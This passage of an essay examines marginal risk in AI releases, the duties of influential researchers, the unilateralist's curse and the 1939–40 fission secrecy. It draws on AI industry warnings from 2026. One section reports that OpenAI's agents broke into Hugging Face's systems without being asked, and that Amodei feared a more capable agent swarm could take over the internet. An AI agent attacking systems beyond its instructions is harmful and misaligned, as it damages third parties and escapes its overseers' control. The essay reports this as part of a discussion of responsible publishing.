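Suppose attackers carry out 100 serious attacks a year before anyone releases a capable model. Twenty developers then release models one after another, and each release raises the yearly number by 5% over the previous level. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release made only a small difference, but after the twentieth release there are about 265 attacks a year.

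Each model raises the number of attacks by the same percentage, but the number added grows from five a year for the first model to nearly 13 for the twentieth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The result also depends on the baseline. After the twentieth release, the number of attacks is 165% higher than in a world without modern AI, but 5% higher than with the models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that some companies compare a model with human performance, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's. It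 warns that risk could rise undetected across the industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the last one a slippery slope.

Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies' safety policies explicitly or implicitly allowed for this comparison with competitors' models. OpenAI's policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed something similar, on the ground that the company's contribution to the risk would be small, and committed it to pressing the US government for regulation.

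Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can tell when relaxing safeguards is harmless. A company would need to know what its competitor's model can do and how well that model's safeguards work, and companies find even their own models hard to assess. For the change to be harmless, criminals would also have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. That last condition is unlikely to hold, because two models may have complementary strengths.

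*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if every company expects the others to be careless, each can use the others to justify its own carelessness. The essay *marginal risk is bs* describes a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. Learning that a second laboratory is just as bad doesn't make the first one's conduct acceptable. Two such laboratories are also nearly twice as dangerous as one, so the example works best against people who confuse a risk that others also create with a risk that others have already made unavoidable.

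Williams and colleagues offer a case from law about harms that really would have happened anyway. A worker has spent time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine. If that excuse succeeded for every operator, the worker would have no claim against anybody. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable for failing to protect him, which is close to Parfit's reasoning about the two gunmen.

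Marginal risk is still a useful measure because a developer deciding on a release needs to know what that release will change. Withholding a model that duplicates a dozen others may hinder defenders and protect nobody. But while a low marginal risk gives one developer reason to expect little from its own restraint, it doesn't show that the combined risk from all releases is acceptable. Judging that requires measuring the combined risk.

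The excuse that someone else would have done it anyway doesn't apply to some harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to a fixed share of the people who ask, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a competitor's equally bad chatbot doesn't reduce that harm. The company with the most users therefore has the weakest claim that its carelessness adds little to what others have already done.

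## Whether influence itself creates duties

Suppose neither the well-known researcher nor the student posts anything this month. If the researcher still owes something that the student doesn't, that duty would have to come from the influence itself rather than from the likely effects of a post. Philosophers have discussed such duties mainly for athletes and other celebrities, and Archer, Dennis and Robb remark in *The Morality of Fame* that contemporary philosophy has contributed surprisingly little to the study of fame.

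### Admired, believed and watched

In 1993 the basketball player Charles Barkley said in a Nike advertisement that he was not a role model. Christopher Wellman (2003) examined this claim in an imagined dialogue between Barkley and another player, Karl Malone. Archer and colleagues present Wellman as arguing that celebrities have a special duty to encourage virtue and not vice because they influence an unusually large number of people. Celebrities get more attention than other people and are often widely admired. Many psychological studies have found that people often want to imitate those they admire.

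Researchers imitate each other too, and a habit picked up from a prominent colleague's post may last long after everyone has forgotten the post.

Epistemic power, or power over other people's beliefs, gives a different reason. Archer and colleagues use the term neutrally, so people can have this power without deserving it. Celebrities have it because people hear what they say, pay attention to what they point out, and come to think that whatever they keep mentioning is important. Very few people have much of this power. The paper cites estimates that online attention has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one account gets everything. Archer and colleagues argue that people with so much power ought not to misuse it, and should therefore do some research before they speak in public.

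The paper's last argument does not depend on people admiring or trusting a celebrity. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has found that many people, though usually slightly less than half, follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it and think that enough others expect it of them. People in a small group can form these expectations by watching each other, but a large, scattered population needs something that everyone notices and knows that everyone else notices, such as the clock tower in a medieval town. Archer and colleagues call this a salience magnet, and a celebrity can be one. Elvis Presley had no medical expertise, but historians credit his polio vaccination on live television in 1956 with helping to persuade teenagers to get vaccinated.

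Publishing norms can work in the same way. Suppose that out of 100 research groups, 30 always warn maintainers before posting an attack, 40 would do so if they thought most other groups did, and 30 never will. While nobody knows what the others do, only 30 groups give warnings. If a prominent researcher's public example convinces the 40 that most groups will give warnings, 70 groups do, and the belief becomes true. The student might set the same example without changing anyone's expectations.

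### Power and capacity

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young considers harms such as sweatshop labour, which arise when many shoppers, retailers and factory owners act within accepted rules. Looking for a culprit often fails in such cases. Young argues that everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, whether or not they deserve blame. What each of them should do depends partly on their power. A large retailer can change conditions in a factory much more easily than a shopper can.

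Careless publishing can arise in a similar way, when students copy their supervisors and conferences reward novelty. But power in Young's sense is different from reach. The chair of a large conference may have only 300 followers and still be able to require every author to describe their precautions, while a researcher whose two million followers are mostly film fans can't change much about how their field publishes.

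In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), David Miller asks who should put a bad situation right. It might be whoever caused it, whoever is to blame for it, whoever has ties to the victims, or whoever is most able to help. If a swimmer is drowning off a crowded beach, the strongest swimmer seems the obvious person to go in. Miller accepts capacity as only one principle among several, partly because it ignores how the situation arose. If only capacity counted, people could cause harm and leave the repair to someone more able. When a flawed method has spread, a well-known researcher may be the best person to circulate a warning, but whoever posted the method should write the correction.

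### Does being copied create a duty?

Randolph Feezell (2005) denies that being imitated is enough to give anyone a role model's obligations. Earl Spurgin (2012) makes the point with a story about children who break into a house, see a couple having sex, and try to copy them. He thinks it would be unreasonable to blame the couple. His main concern is privacy, because people who must always set a good example can't live as they choose. He thinks parents and teachers have role-model obligations only towards their own children or pupils, and only because they took on roles that include those obligations. In his view, celebrities acquire wider obligations if they put themselves forward as examples or use their fame to tell others how to behave.

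This objection is strong against asking famous people to be virtuous in everything they do, but much weaker against a duty that covers only how researchers publish. A researcher's home life is private, but posting an attack program to two million people is a public and professional act. Many prominent researchers also supervise students, which gives them the kind of role Spurgin has in mind, though only towards those students.

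Wellman rejects the objection's assumption that people can acquire special obligations only by choice. Someone may have to help simply because they are uniquely well placed to, like the strong swimmer. The comparison is slightly imperfect, though. A rescue takes ten minutes and fame can last for decades, so a duty that came with fame would have to leave people plenty of time free from it.

A duty to do research before speaking also seems to burden celebrities' free expression, since ordinary people can share uninformed opinions without blame. Archer and colleagues reply with Jeremy Waldron's 1981 argument that people can have a right to do wrong. It could be wrong for a famous researcher to make careless claims about a new attack, and also wrong for a government to silence the researcher for it. This answers the worry about censorship, but Archer and colleagues admit that even an unenforced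 duty may be too demanding. They fall back on a narrower duty not to spread misinformation that can do harm.

The most serious objection is that everyone may have the same duties and only the stakes differ. Archer and colleagues come close to accepting this. They write that their reasons apply to anyone who influences what others do or believe, and that celebrities differ from other people in degree, not kind.

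Even with that concession, the same duty can require very different amounts of work, just as the driver of a petrol tanker has to take more care than other drivers. Influence seems to create no new basic duty, but a duty that a student can meet with almost no effort can take an influential researcher an afternoon. Volunteering to be an example is different because it is more like making a promise, which a person with 200 readers can also do.

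### Why silence is not enough

Archer and colleagues derive three kinds of duty for celebrities in a pandemic. The negative duty is not to spread misinformation or lead the public to trust unreliable people. Oprah Winfrey, who then had 43 million Twitter followers, drew criticism for having promoted Phil McGraw, a television host with no expertise in epidemiology who kept calling for an end to lockdowns. Such endorsements can be unjust to real experts, who get less trust than they deserve, and can harm people who follow the bad advice.

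Celebrities who breach this duty then have a duty to repair the harm. When the British presenter Eamonn Holmes appeared to support the theory that 5G masts spread the virus, many people demanded that he publicly deny the link. A private apology would not have corrected his viewers' beliefs.

A celebrity could satisfy the negative duty by keeping quiet. The football manager Jürgen Klopp came close to this when a reporter asked him about the virus. He replied that what famous people say is not important and that people with knowledge should do the talking. Archer and colleagues think that celebrities also have positive duties. If you hear a colleague dismiss a woman's testimony out of prejudice, you may have a duty to step in, even though you haven't dismissed anyone yourself. In the same way, people who get more attention on a topic than they deserve should try to pass it on to those who deserve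 it. Silence leaves the attention where it was, or lets it drift to someone worse. (Klopp did at least point in the right direction, though he named nobody.)

This duty is normally imperfect, so celebrities can choose when to act on it. In a pandemic it may become perfect, particularly when somebody asks them directly. Celebrities also have an imperfect duty to promote behaviour that slows the disease, but they don't all have to make videos about staying at home, because a few very prominent people may be enough.

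### From celebrities to scientists

The negative duty adds little to the case against posting the software method. The method works, so posting it misleads nobody and takes no trust away from experts. The duty not to harm people does apply, but an estimate of expected harm already covers that concern. So we can't conclude from the researcher's epistemic power that they have a greater duty when sharing true information than the stakes imply.

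The negative duty matters more when researchers exaggerate. Suppose the program broke into three of 40 test systems, and the researcher writes that it can break into any hospital. Readers have good reason to trust an expert and few ways to check the claim, so they may believe it more readily than they would from an actor. The reparative duty then requires the researcher to issue a correction that reaches the same readers.

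Archer and colleagues argue that people have a duty to redirect attention they don't deserve, but scientists usually get attention because of their expertise. A security researcher who gets a lot of attention for views on security isn't taking it away from anyone. But experts often make claims outside their field, which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. An expert on language models who is asked whether a virus could spread through the air is in much the same position as Klopp, with the added danger that the audience may not notice that the question is outside the expert's field.

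Even within a field, well-known people can get attention that others have earned. If the student invented the method and the researcher explained it to two million people, the researcher should credit the student. With dual-use work, giving credit can conflict with the duty of care, because pointing to a little-known program also publicises it. The researcher could name the student and describe the result without linking to the code, so that the student still gets most of the recognition but attackers get less help.

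The argument from coordination carries over best to scientists. It requires only that people notice what a prominent person does, and a scientist can also explain why the norm is a good one.

### The duty to warn

Some duties to speak come from what a person knows and have little to do with fame. A laboratory technician who notices a leak has to tell someone, because the technician knows about a danger that others don't. An audience affects how many people the warning can reach. In AI, many of the people who know most about unreleased models are company employees with no public profile. Several warnings in 2026 came from such employees, and others from some of the best-known people in the industry.

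In July, more than 1,250 researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Information Age describes the letter as a plea to the US government to slow AI development, but the passages it quotes are more cautious. The signatories wrote that the world may need the option to buy time, and that it "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

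The letter contained little new evidence of danger, at least in those passages, but it revealed something about the signatories. An employee who worries privately may assume that colleagues don't, or that speaking up would end a career. Both assumptions are much harder to believe once over a thousand people have signed, including Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. A long list of obscure names may weaken them as much as one famous name.

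The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. He wrote on X that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

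Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal.

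The essay had some of the effect that the coordination argument predicts. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same day to admit evaluators on similar terms, and that Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei. Altman added that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so the company might have acted without the essay. Still, a promise that requires sacrifice is easier to make when a rival has just made the same one.

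Amodei also meets Spurgin's condition for having a role model's duties. He writes that Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. In a second essay, on 30 November, he wrote that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies usually become more interested in the practice. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also sets an example by building ever more powerful models, and that its rivals copy this too. Anyone who volunteers as an example is responsible for both effects.

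#### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower scores are better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of the training data, the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model.

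Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

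The measure has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself. Companies use different test data, and the score misses improvements made after pretraining. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. But Microsoft responded by publishing a score of 0.819 for one of its own models on the same test data, so outsiders could compare the two companies directly. Other companies can now copy this specific disclosure, which helps coordination much more than a general call for caution.

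### When a warning advertises

After he resigned, Coxon wrote that the companies would soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything", Salon reported. Such a warning can also promote the product, because calling a technology dangerous usually implies that it works, and companies that sell AI benefit when people think their models are powerful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the insiders' posts had shocked her, but that some of it might be public relations and marketing, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were approaching stock-market listings.

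An interest of this kind doesn't make a warning false. It reduces how much you can learn from the fact that somebody gave it. Suppose you think a company is as likely to be truly alarmed as not. An alarmed company would issue a warning 90% of the time, and an unalarmed one would do so 60% of the time because the warning makes its product sound impressive. Hearing the warning should then raise your estimate that the company is alarmed from 50% to only 60%. If the warning is so costly that an unalarmed company would issue it just 10% of the time, your estimate should rise to 90%. (The company may still be wrong about the danger, however sincere it is.)

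Coxon gave up his job, so his post is hard to read as marketing for his employer, but the passage that Salon quotes gives readers nothing they can check or act on. OpenAI probably gave something up too when Pachocki's figures were published. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says that leading companies usually guard such data as trade secrets, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing it helps competitors see where OpenAI stands. The same graph shows customers and investors that OpenAI's models improved steeply in 2026, so it is an advertisement as well as a warning. Outsiders can use the numbers whatever the motive was.

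Amodei's essay is harder to judge. Part of it concerns an attack that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had investigated, and outside evaluators could embarrass Anthropic. Yet ten days after calling for a slowdown, the company released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said in a draft of its prospectus that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). According to Dagens PS, Anthropic's explanation was that the slowdown should apply to future models that can fully automate AI research, not to today's.

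Someone can consistently want a rule for everyone while refusing to follow it alone, just as a country can favour mutual disarmament and keep its weapons until others agree. But people who follow norms only when others do will look at how prominent people act, and a release ten days later gave them little reason to expect restraint.

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. The company had also told investors about a delay in October, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators with employee-like access could confirm the delay if they are free to publish their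 findings.

Companies can also have an interest in sounding less alarmed. Wang and Soni write that few companies, if any, have ever warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction, and that the draft spent roughly 80 pages on risks. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complained that the public version mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to make Anthropic seem like a normal company. A company that needs customers and regulators to take it seriously may benefit from sounding powerful, but it also needs to assure investors that it has that power under control. Readers therefore can't tell from a company's suspected motives whether its warnings are too strong or too weak.

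Unflattering details are a better sign. Anthropic disclosed that in a sample week in July, only about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. A company would be unlikely to choose that number for marketing, and it is specific enough for critics to argue about.

Some critics distrust the remedies more than the warnings. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that, after the September essay, they asked whether tighter regulation would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over industry standards. When Amodei called for compulsory testing and other new laws in November, others thought he had asked for too little. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the congressman Greg Casar argues for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Both complaints could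 be fair, because a company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules it finds tolerable.

The opening letter in The Batch's *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* raises a different worry, about organisations that survey the public to find whichever message works. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear human extinction, despite deep disagreement with them. Someone who picks a warning for its effect would have picked another if the survey had come out differently, so the audience can learn very little about the dangers themselves from that choice.

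A prominent person's warning also changes as others repeat it. Amodei's worry about the internet arose from an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it applied only if agents became more capable but behaved just as badly. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* wrongly told readers that the incident took place in a joint project between the two companies. Amodei didn't make that mistake, so he has no reparative duty of the kind Archer and colleagues describe. But he could correct it in one sentence and reach far more people than Hugging Face's engineers could, which is the kind of easy help that Wellman and Miller think capable people owe.

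## Who should decide when many researchers could publish

When several people have a dangerous result, any one of them can publish it and the others can't take it back. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a team of vaccine researchers who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing could help people develop defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the team think publishing is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

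The unilateralist's curse is the problem that when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the act happens more often than it should. This can happen even if no one is unusually careless, because everyone makes some error in estimating what a release is worth, and the person with the highest estimate is the one who acts. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

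### The arithmetic of acting alone

Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and n researchers are in a position to make it. Each of them independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good. As with the chance of at least one attack in the audience model, the chance that at least one of them releases the result is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10%, the chance of a release is 10% with one researcher, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

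Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of people's errors. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. If the true value is −1, in standard deviations of the error, each person has about a 16% chance of judging the release to be good. With four people, the chance of a release is about 50%. As the group grows, the highest estimate tends to move further from the true value, even though the average tends to move closer to it.

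The reverse problem arises when any one person can block a good initiative. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so one mistaken judgement can stop a good one. The table compares four ways for five researchers to decide about a release, assuming each has an independent 10% chance of judging a good release to be bad or a bad release to be good.

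| Who decides | Chance that a bad release happens | Chance that a good release doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Anyone can veto | 0.001% | 41% |
| One person, chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| A majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |

### Talking, holding back and voting

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to remove the excess of such decisions that the unilateralist's curse produces.

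The researchers could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but they may not know who else has the result, and the evidence itself may be too dangerous to share. Even fully informed people can still disagree.

A researcher who can't consult the others can still account for their judgment by assuming they have decided against release. If only one of four researchers wants to release a result, that researcher's estimate of its value is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when the true values of possible releases vary around zero about as much as the errors in people's estimates. A person who alone can release a result should do so on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1. If four people follow this rule, a release with a true value of −1 happens about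 9% of the time, compared with 50% if each acts on any estimate above zero. A release with a true value of 1 still happens 94% of the time.

Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that researchers keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards release, but nobody would accept that rule. Researchers could instead follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

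It is hard to say who should vote. A vote limited to people who could release a capability would exclude the people its release would affect, as well as those who could have developed it but decided it was too dangerous. For instance, a vote among people who have built AI hacking agents would exclude every researcher who refused to build one.

The main objection is that dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably opposed the leak, so if he had followed an imaginary vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

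Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember dissenters who were right more readily than those who did damage. They also suggest that a wider electorate, including outsiders, might have supported Ellsberg. The second reply is weaker because a principle gives little guidance if you can widen the electorate until you get the answer you want. They are more convincing when they argue that the curse may once have been useful because it offset too much deference to authority. Modern science rewards originality, so there may now be less deference to offset.

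The principle also applies only among people who are judging what is best for everyone. Ellsberg's colleagues may have had their own reasons to keep the papers secret, and a person exposing an institution's failures shouldn't need the approval of most of its members. A researcher deciding whether to post an attack program is rarely in that position.

### What a larger audience changes

Bostrom and colleagues assume that a release has the same value whoever makes it, which isn't true if the researchers have very different audiences. Suppose ten people have worked out a harmful method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to post it. One has two million readers and the other nine have 200 each. The chance that at least one of them posts it is 65%, but in most of those cases only people with small audiences do. The researcher with two million readers accounts for more than 99.9% of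 the expected readers.

That makes the researcher's restraint extremely valuable if posts to small audiences don't spread. But if any post soon reaches everyone, as the news of the HIV variant did, the researcher's silence lowers the chance of wide release only from 65% to 61%, because any of the other nine might still post.

Others may also copy the researcher's restraint. If a public explanation persuaded the other nine to take more care, and halved each one's chance of misjudging the release, the chance that at least one of them posts the method would fall from 61% to 37%. A careless release by the researcher could instead make the others less careful with the next method. If it doubled each one's chance of misjudging that method, the chance that at least one of them posts it would rise to 87%. Explaining a decision not to publish also carries a risk, since it tells people that there is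 something to find.

There is some evidence that scientists can hold back together. In his paper on isolationism, Thomas Douglas describes a pause in H5N1 bird flu research after groups led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made the virus spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, both men and other scientists agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas calls this kind of evidence anecdotal and doesn't say how much the prominence of the two leaders mattered.

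Prominence can also make a group's decision worse. The majority vote in the table works so well because the five researchers make independent mistakes. If four of them adopt the opinion of a famous fifth, the group makes a mistake whenever that person does, and every figure in the table becomes 10%. This lowers the risk of a mistake if any one of them could have released the result, but it makes a majority vote more than ten times as likely to go wrong. A well-known researcher who wants good advice should therefore ask for other people's views before giving their own.

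### The fission secret, 1939–1940

Nuclear physicists faced this problem when they realised that splitting uranium atoms might release enough neutrons to split more of them, in a chain reaction. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs their attempt at secrecy from letters and interviews. The main organiser was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had worried about chain reactions for more than five years but in 1939 had no job or home. That January he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, to keep work on fission secret, but Fermi answered "Nuts!" and dismissed the idea.

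On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi still thought secrecy was wrong, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

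Many people promised their support, including two leading British physicists and a group in Washington working on the same question. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible and that the secret could be kept, but he went along with the plan.

Joliot's team refused, replying that the plan was reasonable but came too late because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard explained that this work concerned a harmless side effect of fission, but Joliot cabled back that he would publish. On 22 April his team reported that each split atom released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. The Columbia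 group gave up and published too.

The unilateralist's curse explains only part of this. The French team judged the danger differently from Szilard, expecting nuclear power long before nuclear bombs. But they also believed in open science and feared they would lose credit and funding to anyone who published first. Above all, they doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. A researcher can think general secrecy would be best and still publish because they expect somebody else to. A credible promise from the others not to publish might solve that problem, but better estimates of the danger won't. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

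#### How the journals came to withhold papers

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and asked the US government's uranium committee to organise secrecy. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists could censor themselves.

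Szilard also pointed out to the committee that secrecy is harder on some people than others. A physicist who had not yet made a name gave up a great deal by not publishing, and he thought such people should get compensation, perhaps through higher salaries. A famous scientist can usually wait without losing much. By the same reasoning, the well-known researcher with two million readers would lose less than the student by withholding an attack program, and would also prevent more harm.

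Over the next few months physicists withheld two important results. Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it suitable as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that a reactor's chain reaction can continue. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but kept it secret at the request of George Pegram, a senior colleague. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later called plutonium, which could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it.

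Then, in June, two physicists in Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send papers on fission to his committee, which would decide which to withhold and circulate those privately. He expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any help from the government.

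Weart writes that publishing the figure for how readily carbon absorbs neutrons "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, so they relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Nobody can know what they would have done with the right figure.

The case shows that scientists can keep a secret without a law, even after an earlier attempt has failed. But Breit had advantages that AI researchers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor, and the German advance through France had changed people's minds about secrecy. An AI researcher can post a method to two million people without asking an editor. Secrecy also didn't keep the knowledge from everyone who might use it to kill people, since the idea in Turner's paper led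 to the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

### Sharing the responsibility

Breit's committee took over a decision that physicists had been making alone. Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility researchers can hand over to such a committee.

Seumas Miller, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book, argues that scientists are jointly responsible for the foreseeable and morally important consequences of their work. His reason is that they depend on each other, since they build on one another's results and repeat one another's experiments to check them. He also argues that, as human beings, they share a responsibility not to give others the means to intentionally do great harm, although he allows exceptions.

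In Miller's view, joint responsibility isn't always divided into shares. If five men each stab a sixth and he dies, each is fully responsible for the death, even if no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. But a scientist who made a tiny contribution to mapping the human genome, alongside a great many others over many years, may have only a small part of the responsibility for its consequences. Someone else's decision to misuse the work can also reduce the scientists' responsibility without removing it. If the harm is unlikely, far in the future and dependent on many other people's acts, the scientists may have none.

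Five people who write and post an attack program together are closer to the first case, because each knows what the whole program does. The many programmers who wrote the ordinary software it relies on are closer to the second. A sixth person who shares the program with two million readers can't claim that their contribution was tiny, even if they wrote none of it.

Miller also explains why researchers often fail to act on a joint responsibility. A company might prefer not to do a dangerous experiment but go ahead because it expects a less scrupulous competitor to do it. University scientists compete for status and funding, and governments want their own industries and armed forces to keep up. He therefore doubts that individual governments can be relied on to regulate their own scientists adequately.

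#### A division of moral labour

Douglas considers whether individual scientists could leave the problem of misuse entirely to others. He calls this view restricted isolationism, because it would excuse researchers and research groups but not governments or the scientific community as a whole. One argument for it is that a single scientist can't slow research down, since someone else will soon produce the same result. Douglas cites the bird flu pause in reply, and adds that small delays may add up as later discoveries build on earlier ones. He also argues that people can have reason not to join a group that does wrong even if their own part makes no difference.

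He takes the idea of a division of moral labour more seriously. Lawyers argue for their own clients and leave it to the legal system to produce fair verdicts. Scientists might similarly pursue knowledge and leave expert bodies to assess misuse. That would avoid duplicate assessments and assign the work to people who know about security and ethics as well as science. An expert body could also assess a whole kind of research at once.

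But this works only if the expert bodies do their part. Douglas (2014) found that research ethics committees generally didn't consider how people might misuse the results, and neither did most funders. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) suggests that matters haven't improved much, concluding that few if any of the parties with responsibilities, from researchers to governments, are meeting them.

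Douglas adds that even good institutions shouldn't relieve scientists of the duty completely. A quick check in the rare cases with a clear and severe risk would take little effort and might prevent a disaster. Those are also the cases that raise a dual-use problem, so the division of labour doesn't excuse scientists from dealing with it. A large audience makes such cases more common. On the earlier figures, misuse of the software method is very unlikely with the student's audience but probable with the researcher's, so the researcher could not leave the matter to others, though the student perhaps could.

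#### Less biased assessors

Ori Lev and Arnon Keren, in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, examine the opposite view, that scientists alone are responsible because they are well placed to see how others could misuse their work. They reject the idea that science is too valuable for scientists to spend time on misuse, because the benefits of science don't always outweigh its risks. But they also argue that scientists have no good way to carry the whole responsibility. The precautionary principle gives them little guidance, and if they weigh the risks and benefits themselves, bias and limited knowledge will cause mistakes. Lev and Keren would therefore divide the work between scientists and others who can reach less biased and more complete conclusions.

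This fits the unilateralist's curse, since the researcher who most wants to publish is the one most likely to have overestimated the value of publishing. But outside assessors have biases too. A security agency that gets blamed for attacks but gets no credit for discoveries will tend to block too much. If several such bodies each have a veto, good work faces the same odds as in the second row of the table. A single body required to weigh benefits as well as risks would be better.

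### When everyone points to someone else

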